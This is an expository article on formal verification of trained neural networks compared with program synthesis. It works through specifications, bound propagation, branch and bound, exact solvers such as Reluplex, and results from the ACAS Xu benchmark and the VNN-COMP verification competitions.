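# Formal verification of neural networks and program synthesis: what each can guarantee about learned behaviour

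## What a formal guarantee says and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software or hardware meets a precisely written requirement. In program synthesis, someone writes the requirement first, and a computer constructs a program to meet it. Researchers developed both for ordinary code and circuits. Machine learning is a harder case because it usually produces a neural network, which nobody writes line by line, and the usual evidence that a network behaves well is its score on a test set.

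*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both proofs about programs and machines that learn back to Alan Turing. In 1949 Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas, which is still roughly how people prove things about programs. A year earlier he had described "unorganized machines", a very simple ancestor of today's neural networks. The two lines of work had almost nothing to do with each other until recently.

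### A network is a function

A trained network performs a fixed calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. The calculation alternates between two steps. The first multiplies the incoming values by constants, sums the results and adds another constant. These constants are the network's *weights*, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The second step applies a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to that sum. The most popular one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero.

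Albarghouthi's smallest network has one input and computes f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). A network that reads handwritten digits can use the same two steps with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image) and ten outputs, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the largest output.

Being able to read every weight in a network doesn't help much in predicting what it does on untested inputs. Suppose an engineer wants the small network above to output at most 2 whenever x is between 0 and 1. She tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5, and the network passes all six tests, but at 0.6 it outputs 2.2.

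Testing up to x = 1 would have caught that one, but for images nobody can run enough tests to cover the range. If each pixel in a picture of a digit can get lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range of 256 grey shades, it has at least 26 permitted values. The neighbourhood of that single picture then contains more than 10^1,100 images. This is also a practical worry. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recall the discovery by Szegedy's group that changes too small for a person to notice could flip the answers of even the most accurate networks.

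A proof covers every input in the set at once, even when there are infinitely many. If x is at most 1, then 2x + 1 is at most 3, and replacing negative values with zero can't raise it above 3, so the small network never exceeds 3 on that range. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that statistical checks such as cross-validation test only a finite number of inputs, so a guarantee over all of them needs methods that reason symbolically about the network.

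### System, environment, property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the form of such guarantees. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that an artefact meets its specification. It takes a model S of the system, a model E of the environment, and a property Φ, and returns yes or no depending on whether S satisfies Φ in E. A claim that a system is "verified" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies Φ and E. In the paper's running example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. S models the car, Φ is the distance rule, and E has to account for everything else on the road.

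For a network on its own the scheme takes a simpler shape. A *precondition* P picks out the inputs that the guarantee covers, a *postcondition* Q describes acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to settle whether

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

P and Q together make up the *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must do over a stated set of inputs or situations. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, while the network's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500, which means the network must not rate doing nothing too poorly when the intruder is distant and slow.

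The most studied specification is *local robustness*, which requires the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given input. For the digit above, P admits every image whose pixels are all within 0.1 of the original, and Q requires the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that robustness concerns images that are in no dataset, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone. Even people who otherwise work only from examples end up writing a specification when they want this property.

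A *counterexample* is a concrete input on which the specification fails, like x = 0.6 in the earlier example. It can be checked by running the network once, which is simpler than checking a proof.

In the P-and-Q form, the precondition covers most of E, because the outside world supplies only an input. When the network controls something, its output also affects its next input. A steering command, for example, changes where the aircraft will be a second later, so E must also describe how aircraft move.

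A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved, and a *complete* one, given enough time, proves every true property in its class. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine and a complete verifier to reach either a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Either soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound and one that always answers "proved" misses no true property. Achieving both takes a lot of computation, so many practical tools are sound but not complete. When such a tool returns no answer, the property may still be true.

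### Train and then prove, or specify and then construct

One way to get a guarantee is to train a network as usual, freeze its weights, and give it to a verifier with a specification. Ordinary training improves a score on examples without ensuring the specified property, which may well be false. If it is false, the engineer gets a counterexample, retrains the network or accepts a narrower precondition, and tries again.

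The other way is to begin with Φ and search for an S that satisfies it. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes early *deductive* approaches, in which a theorem prover constructs a proof of the specification and the program is extracted from that proof. Such a program satisfies its specification by construction, on every input that the specification covers. But the search is not guaranteed to be fast, or even to end. Users also found that writing a complete specification was often as complicated as writing the program.

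Because of that second difficulty, researchers turned to a different kind of synthesis, in which the user supplies examples. The best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. A user types "Smith, J." next to "John Smith", and FlashFill constructs a small program to fill in the rest of the column. According to Gulwani and colleagues, millions of programs in its search space may fit that one example. One of them takes the last word, a comma and the first initial. Another could ignore its input and print "Smith, J." every time. (The simplified version of FlashFill's language that Gulwani and Jain describe in *Programming by Examples* (2019) has an operator for constant strings, so it can express such a program.) Both programs are correct if the example is the specification. FlashFill ranks the programs to choose between them, which amounts to guessing what the user meant. The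 guess is often right, but it isn't proven, so synthesis from examples guarantees by itself only that the program gives the right output on those examples.

In this respect, example-based synthesis is more like training a network than like deductive synthesis. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, remark that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. According to Gulwani and Jain, though, example-based synthesis yields short programs that a person can read and edit, and it suits simple, well-defined tasks, whereas machine learning suits "fuzzy" ones and doesn't promise perfect precision.

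### Sorting a list and recognising a pedestrian

Which of the two routes is open depends on the task. Gulwani and Jain write out the entire specification for sorting. The program receives an array A of n items and returns an array B such that

- B[i] ≤ B[i+1] for every i from 1 to n − 1, and
- B is a permutation of A.

The specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, including duplicates. Without the second condition, a program could return n zeros and pass. The specification covers arrays of every length, including ones longer than anybody will ever test, and almost nobody would dispute it. It doesn't cover speed or memory, so anyone who cares about those has to add them. Given such a specification, there is little reason to train a network to sort.

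Salay and Czarnecki ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody has a complete one. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and the evidence they cite suggests that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. A full specification over camera images would have to divide all possible grids of pixels into those that show a pedestrian and those that don't, including images of someone in a wheelchair, someone half hidden by a van and someone in a costume. Xie and colleagues make the same point about stop signs. If an engineer could describe every essential feature of every stop sign in terms of pixels, she could program the detector from that description and skip the learning. People therefore tend to use neural networks for tasks that have no exact specification.

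*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an automatic emergency brake, requires the recognition component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. The requirement gives an exact time but leaves the reader to interpret "pedestrians". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a more precise example, in which the box that the detector draws must be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. A program can check this only on images in which a person has already marked the pedestrian, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the box with.

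Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much a missing specification limits verification and testing. They took the methods that ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive software, recommends, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if engineers can read and interpret the implementation.

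Some properties of neural networks can still be proved. Albarghouthi calls full functional correctness, the kind Turing proved for a factorial program, unrealistic for learned tasks, but people can still specify some properties that a good network should have, such as robustness. Robustness doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust.

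Φ can also be made more meaningful. Seshia and colleagues would specify the whole car rather than the detector, since keeping a minimum distance is easy to write down and doesn't mention machine learning. Xie and colleagues train a second network g to recognise stop signs, then use the verifier to prove that whenever g detects a sign, the driving network f brakes. Both ideas are sensible, but they move the difficulty from Φ to E or g. A proof about the whole car needs an E that covers the street and the camera, and a proof relative to g is only as good as g. The proof still succeeds if both networks miss the same faded sign, which is why Xie and colleagues want g trained on different data from f.

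### Where a correct proof can miss the world

Each of the three letters stands for something on paper, and each can differ from what people care about.

S is a model of the system, and the running implementation can differ from it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers usually work on a translated copy of the network, and that many treat its arithmetic as exact although real hardware rounds. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold of the running system, such as the verifier, the compiler and the chip. Even seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the more thorough proofs, has a trusted base. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one family of processors, along with hardware that works to specification. The seL4 project presents the list as an advantage, because a sceptic can examine a few small items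 instead of many thousands of lines of code. That seems right if the list is complete.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs, each designed to run across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. In a mailing-list discussion, Faria (2017) quotes the paper as saying that the bugs were in the specification, in the thin layer of code that connects the verified parts to everything else, and in the auxiliary tools. The researchers spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for errors in the verified protocols, but found none.

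The specification Φ can be wrong in a way that no verifier will detect. It can be too weak, or it can describe the wrong thing. The seL4 project warns that proofs establish what someone has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

E is probably the hardest of the three for systems that act in the physical world. Formal verification had its early successes with things like device drivers, where the boundary between system and surroundings is clear. Seshia and colleagues explain that engineers there can afford an *over-approximate* environment model, one that allows more behaviour than can really occur. This is the safe direction in which to err, because a property that survives the impossible cases survives the possible ones too. Rush-hour traffic is different. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model generous enough to include everything produces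 so many spurious counterexamples that the exercise becomes useless. (Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to demand proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems, needs an E for the physical world.)

A network on its own has a smaller version of the same problem in its precondition. The inputs it will receive in use are usually a small part of all possible inputs, and in most cases, as Cordeiro and colleagues observe, nobody has a mathematical definition of that part. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. An image of a pedestrian in a kind of snowstorm that the training photographs lack will probably fall outside every region. The guarantee then doesn't apply to that image, and the proof includes no check that would reveal this. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend that designers look for assumptions about the environment that the system can check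 while it runs.

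## How a verifier proves a property of a trained network

Let X be the set of inputs that a precondition picks out, and Y the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts. For a trained network f, the verifier has to settle whether

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The input set X is usually a box, as in local robustness, where each input variable has a minimum and a maximum. The output set Y is usually defined by a short list of linear inequalities, such as "the score for 7 is higher than the score for 1".

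Many verifiers reduce this to checking whether a single number stays positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the specification as an extra layer at the end of the network, so that the property holds if the new output is positive for every input in X. For a picture of a 7, that output would be the score for 7 minus the score for 1, and the verifier would repeat the check for the other eight digits. Each check requires finding the lowest value the output can take over X, or at least proving that this value is positive.

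A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1.

We call the first unit A and the second B. The property to prove is that h never exceeds 1. It holds, but with no margin. Along the whole edge x1 = 1, A outputs 1 − x2 and B outputs x2, so h is exactly 1.

### Why the ReLU makes this hard

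A ReLU unit is *active* when its weighted input sum z is positive, and it passes z on unchanged. When z is negative, the unit is *inactive* and outputs 0. In each state, its output is a linear function of z. If a verifier could establish that every unit stays in one known state throughout X, it could treat the network as a single linear function there. It could then check the property by linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear constraints), which solvers handle well.

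The difficulty comes from undecided units, which are active for some inputs in X and inactive for others. A network with n undecided units has up to 2^n combinations of unit states, each with its own linear function. There are at most four combinations for h, but up to about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 undecided units.

A general-purpose SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver combines logical case analysis with arithmetic, and Albarghouthi warns that it may end up considering both states of every ReLU. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested four SMT solvers and the optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the SMT solvers answered none of the queries, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three quickly and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it timed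 out whenever it had to split into cases.

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*, which is a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the cases altogether. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every instance. A quick method for any one of these problems would give a quick method for all of them.

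The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause joins three statements with "or", for example "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let the network have one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then detect that the example clause has failed:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b).

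The detector for the clause "a or b or not c" outputs 1 when a and b are false and c is true, which is the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven. If every clause has such a detector and the output y1 is defined as 1 minus their sum, y1 equals 1 only when every clause is satisfied.

Because X is a box, inputs can also be fractions such as 0.5. If every variable is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, so no detector fires and every puzzle appears solvable. The network therefore needs a second output, y2, that is positive unless all the inputs are 0 or 1. This takes only two units per variable, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y2 can be the sum of these expressions over all the variables. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network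 could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems called SAT ReLU, which turns a Boolean formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v units. Its designer generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, with up to 100 variables each, to catch bugs in verifiers by checking their results against known answers. Most test problems can't be used this way because their correct answers aren't known in advance.

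Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, saw no reason to doubt the result but found flaws in the original proofs and repaired them. One flaw is in the step meant to keep each input near 0 or 1. The 2017 construction computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε, but every x from 0 to 1 passes that test, including 0.5. The longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is already hard with one hidden layer and one output, so depth isn't the cause of the hardness.

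NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input that violates the property. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, in general, that none exists.

### Intervals

A verifier can avoid working through the cases if it computes limits on the network's values instead of exact values. *Bound propagation* computes these limits layer by layer. Its simplest form, interval propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight.

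The difference x1 − x2 is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 = −1, and x1 + x2 − 1 also lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so h is at most 2.

That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, which needs a bound of 1. The method treats A and B as independent, although they share their inputs. A reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and B only at (1, 1), so reaching 2 would require x2 to be both 0 and 1. In a deep network the same mistake can occur at every layer, and the intervals tend to grow.

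Interval propagation is sound because the true values always lie inside the intervals. It isn't complete, and here it returns an inconclusive result for a property that is true.

### Straight lines around the bend

A better method keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. The ReLU has a bend at zero, so no single line describes it, but two lines can enclose it. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above. Then

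αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

*Linear relaxation* bounds the output of a ReLU unit between two lines. If the unit's input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 over the input set X, the upper line joins the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α, which the verifier chooses between 0 and 1. Units that are always active or always inactive on X need no approximation. The method called CROWN uses this pair of lines.

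CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, then replaces each undecided unit with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the layer before, and CROWN repeats the procedure until only the inputs are left. It then finds the corner of the input box where the expression is largest, which is trivial.

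In the example l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2 and

h ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 = x1 + 1/2.

The two x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not account for. The bound falls from 2 to 1.5, reached at x1 = 1, but this still does not prove the property. The remaining gap comes from replacing the bend in each unit's activation function with a straight upper line. At the point (1, 0.5), both units output 0.5, while their upper lines give 0.75.

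*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares this backward pass to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training. Both go through the network from output to input and take about the same time. The verifier needs extra computation because it must have l and u for each hidden unit before it can draw the lines. Running the same procedure again for each unit, with that unit as the output, gives the tightest bounds.

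A linear programming solver can find somewhat tighter bounds than CROWN on many networks. It combines the upper line with both ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, which together form a triangle around the bend, whereas CROWN uses only one lower line. According to Wang and colleagues, such solvers require a lot of computation on large networks. On h they would also give 1.5, since only the upper lines matter there. Both kinds of relaxation are sound but incomplete.

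### Splitting into cases

The lines are loose only where a unit is undecided, so a verifier can pick an undecided unit and treat its two states separately. In each case that unit becomes exactly linear. If the bound is good enough the case is closed, and otherwise the verifier splits it on another unit. This is *branch and bound*, and it finishes the example:

- A inactive (x1 ≤ x2). Then h is just B, which is at most 1, so the case is closed.
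- A active (x1 ≥ x2). Then h = x1 − x2 + B. With the upper line for B this is at most (3x1 − x2)/2, which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 0). The case stays open, and the verifier splits on B.
  - A and B both active. Then h = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1.
  - A active, B inactive. Then h = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.

The three closed cases cover the whole square, so h ≤ 1 everywhere. There were four combinations of states, but the verifier closed the first case without splitting it on B. In a network with hundreds of undecided units, closing a case near the top of the tree can rule out a huge number of combinations at once. This makes the method usable, although the number of cases is still exponential in the worst case.

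Branch and bound on ReLU units is complete. After enough splits no unit is undecided, every remaining case is linear, and a linear problem has an exact answer. (The verifier must take the conditions that define each case into account, such as x1 ≥ x2. Those conditions made no difference in the example, but in general they do.)

A verifier can also split the input box. Li and colleagues recommend splitting the input for which the coefficient in the current linear bound, multiplied by the width of the input's range, is largest. The bound for h was x1 + 1/2, so x2 has coefficient zero and the verifier splits x1. On the left half, where x1 ≤ 1/2, the bound is already at most 1, which proves the property there. On the right half, both units have inputs between −1/2 and 1. The new lines give the upper bound 4x1/3, so its maximum falls from 1.5 to 1.33.

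But splitting on inputs would never finish the example. A stays undecided in any box around the corner (1, 1), however small. Its upper line therefore lies slightly above zero at the corner, where A itself is zero, and the upper bound on h stays slightly above 1. Splitting on inputs could prove h ≤ 1.001 but not h ≤ 1. It needs a gap between the true maximum and the limit, which many practical properties have. It is also more attractive when there are few inputs to divide. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say that their verifier splits on inputs for smaller problems and on units for larger ReLU networks.

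### Exact solvers

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts from some assignment of values to the variables and repairs violated constraints until none is left or no repair is possible. Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables, one for the unit's input and one for its output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily.

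Katz and colleagues illustrate Reluplex on a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too low, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also sets the output of the ReLU(x) unit to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU constraint, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5. The unit's input no longer matches x, so Reluplex sets x to 0.5 as well. It then sets the other unit's input to −0.5. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found a valid input, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases.

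In the experiments, Reluplex split on a unit only after trying to repair it five times. It also tightened bounds while it searched, and splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the state of all the others. When a contradiction appeared, Reluplex traced it to the split responsible and undid everything done after that split. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds to answer each of the eight queries that the general-purpose solvers had failed to solve.

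All eight of those queries had a solution. When no counterexample exists, as with h ≤ 1, no series of repairs can succeed, and the solver has to rule out every case. Reluplex would need the same three cases as above. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) therefore describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, in which a simplified problem without the ReLU constraints serves the same purpose as the bounds.

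Katz and colleagues prove that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete. However, their program uses rounded arithmetic for speed, which they say doesn't guarantee soundness. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is still one of the main verifiers of this family.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact approach. It adds a variable d to each undecided unit, which must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and four linear constraints on the unit's output y:

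y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints combine to give y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from before. So a mixed-integer solver that first relaxes d and then splits on it works much like the methods above. It is also exact, apart from rounding, but the number of cases limits it to fairly small networks.

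### What α,β-CROWN optimises

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2025 competition, combines CROWN's backward pass with branch and bound. The Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

The α are the slopes of the lower lines. They did not affect the bound on h, because both units have positive weights. The slope does matter in the expression z/2 − ReLU(z), where the ReLU has a negative weight. For z between −1 and 1, the true maximum of this expression is 0. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives (1/2 − α)z, so the upper bound is 0.5 with α = 0 or α = 1, and 0 with α = 1/2. A fixed rule for the slope would often miss the best value, especially when thousands of slopes interact.

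The β, which are Lagrange multipliers, account for the conditions that splitting creates. Plain bound propagation uses only the box and ignores these conditions. Suppose a verifier has split on A and, in the case x1 ≤ x2, needs an upper bound on 2x1 − x2. The maximum over the whole square is 2, at the corner (1, 0), but that corner violates x1 ≤ x2. The verifier therefore adds β(x2 − x1) to the expression, with β at least zero. The added term is never negative when x1 ≤ x2, so an upper bound on the new expression is also an upper bound on the old one. With β = 1 the new expression is x1, and the bound drops from 2 to 1, the true maximum for this case. With β = 3 the bound is 2 again, so the verifier needs to choose β carefully.

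Wang and colleagues point out that bound propagation without such a term often fails to detect that a combination of splits is impossible. A verifier may then keep splitting a case that contains no inputs, and it loses completeness unless it runs a separate, computationally intensive check.

α,β-CROWN improves all these numbers together with a few steps of gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. Any α between 0 and 1 and any β of at least zero give a valid bound. The optimisation can therefore stop early, or go badly, and the bound will be looser but still true. The verifier can also tune the limits l and u of the hidden units in the same way. This is how it sometimes beats linear programming solvers, which take those limits as fixed.

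These calculations suit a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs the same operation on many numbers at once. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and only the numbers differ from case to case. Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of cases simultaneously. The simplex method benefits much less from extra processors because it is a long chain of small steps, each of which depends on the last. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound with a linear programming solver on a common set of image-recognition problems. The looser bounds created more cases to check, but each bound took so much less time to compute that verification was still faster overall.

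In normal use branch and bound comes last. Li and colleagues describe a typical run on control problems:

1. An attack follows gradients towards inputs that might violate the property. If it finds one, the run is over.
2. A single round of bound propagation tries to prove the property outright.
3. Branch and bound takes over if neither has worked, and continues until it has an answer or runs out of time.

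The time limit means that a complete verifier can still return "unknown", and on hard problems it often does.

### Choosing where to split

The order of the splits can matter a great deal, especially near the top of the tree, because a poor early choice affects every later case below it. Older rules score each undecided unit by a quick estimate of how much splitting it would tighten the bounds. Filtered smart branching, until recently the best rule in α,β-CROWN, uses such an estimate to shortlist splits, then tries each one and picks the one that helps most.

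*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which unit to split by simulating two successive splits for each candidate. In Marabou, it counts how many other units each simulated split settles. If one branch settles a units and the other settles b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), which favours splits that settle similar numbers in both branches. A split that settles five in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine and one scores about 0.8. Because the simulation takes a lot of computation, the verifier uses it only for the first five levels of the tree and then returns to an ordinary rule.

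The abstract reports up to 57% more solved instances, where an instance is one network with one property and a time limit. That figure comes from running Marabou on 235 problems, with 30 minutes for each. The properties cover broad regions of inputs, defined by which units are active, and are hard for verifiers. Marabou solved 30 problems with an older branching rule called BaBSR and 47 with lookahead, which still left 188 unsolved. The gain is also sensitive to tuning, since changing the depth setting from five to four or six reduced the number solved from 47 to 36.

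Lookahead had a smaller effect elsewhere. On a set of 120 problems about networks used in computer systems, it raised the number Marabou solved from 82 to 94 with one older rule and left it at 80 with another. On handwritten digits, the changes ranged from three fewer to eleven more problems solved out of 500. Lookahead can waste time on easy problems, and it increased the time for one from 0.22 seconds to 2.48. But it cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66.

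With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved one extra instance on each of two networks and no extra instances on the other four. Lookahead also cut the average time on proofs that needed branch and bound by 15% to 24%. The gain is probably modest because filtered smart branching already includes a one-split lookahead, which provides much of the benefit.

Simulated splits also produce facts the verifier can reuse. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and another computes ReLU(x − 0.2). If the first is active, the second must be too, so the verifier can skip any case where only the first is active. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) try both states of every undecided unit before the search begins and collect such implications. During the search, a fast logic solver checks each new case against these implications and discards any that contradict them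 before the verifier computes bounds.

The implications can also shorten the records that verifiers keep of closed cases. Modern verifiers already record a combination of, say, ten states if it contains no counterexample, and skip it wherever it recurs. If three of the ten states follow from the other seven, Davis and Wu remove those three, so the record rules out every case that contains the seven.

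With these additions and a limit of 20 minutes per problem, Marabou proved 137 properties of handwritten-digit networks, up from 102. On the collision-avoidance networks, its proofs rose from 99 to 124. On a set of sentence classifiers, it found more proofs but 21 fewer counterexamples, because the search visited the cases in a different order and sometimes ran out of time before reaching a counterexample. α,β-CROWN again gained less, with one to four more proofs on each of four sets of 200 image problems.

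## What has been proved about networks, and at what cost

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks have been a standard test for verifiers since Katz and colleagues tried the verifier Reluplex on them in 2017. The system has 45 networks, each with about 13,000 parameters and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five advisories (recommended manoeuvres), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

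One of the proved properties is the rule about a distant, slow intruder from the first section. With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, it reads

ρ ≥ 55,947 and v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60 ⇒ y_COC ≤ 1,500,

where y_COC is the score for "clear of conflict", the advisory to do nothing. The property leaves both angles free, so a proof covers an intruder in any direction and on any heading. Robustness proofs for image classifiers cover only the surroundings of one example picture. Here an engineer can describe a whole region of flight situations, because each of the five inputs means something by itself.

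The standard set has 186 problems, made up of four properties that apply to all 45 networks and six that apply to one network each. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. On the first 44 problems in their list of run times, all of which ended in proofs, the verifier PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per problem, not counting start-up.

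A problem counts as solved whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. Of the 186 problems, 139 ended in a proof and 47 in a counterexample, so the network breaks the rule in a quarter of the cases. The 2026 competition also had 50 new ACAS Xu problems labelled as monotonicity properties, which compare two runs of a network and require the larger input to give the larger output. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers were still waiting for a description of the set, so it is hard to judge how much these failures would matter in flight.

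### The annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Anyone may propose a benchmark, a set of related instances whose time limits may total at most six hours. A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

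In 2025 eight teams submitted verifiers and one withdrew, which left seven in the ranking. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and the extended track had 9. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 2,575 instances in the regular track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples) and all 245 extended ones. This was the sixth consecutive win for its team, led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports the first four.

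The runner-up was a newcomer called Vibecheck, which decided 3,108 regular instances and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed it over two months, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to write it. It combines known techniques with a fast GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new.

The set of problems also changed, so the rise from 2,575 to 3,164 cannot be read as a year's progress. α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate in 2026 falls to 91% without one benchmark, whose 1,080 problems make up almost a third of the regular instances. Those problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs each, and α,β-CROWN decided all of them.

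Many of the other instances are easy as well. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation, and stops without an answer if neither works. It never splits a problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues report that it decided 1,551 instances, nearly half of the regular track, including 149 of 150 problems about malware detectors. Kaulen argues that a benchmark this pipeline can solve no longer measures much.

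### Size against property

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to well over a hundred million. This table shows the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on some of them. "Open" means that the verifier gave no answer in time.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | Stability in a band of states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
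| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label near an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label near an image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
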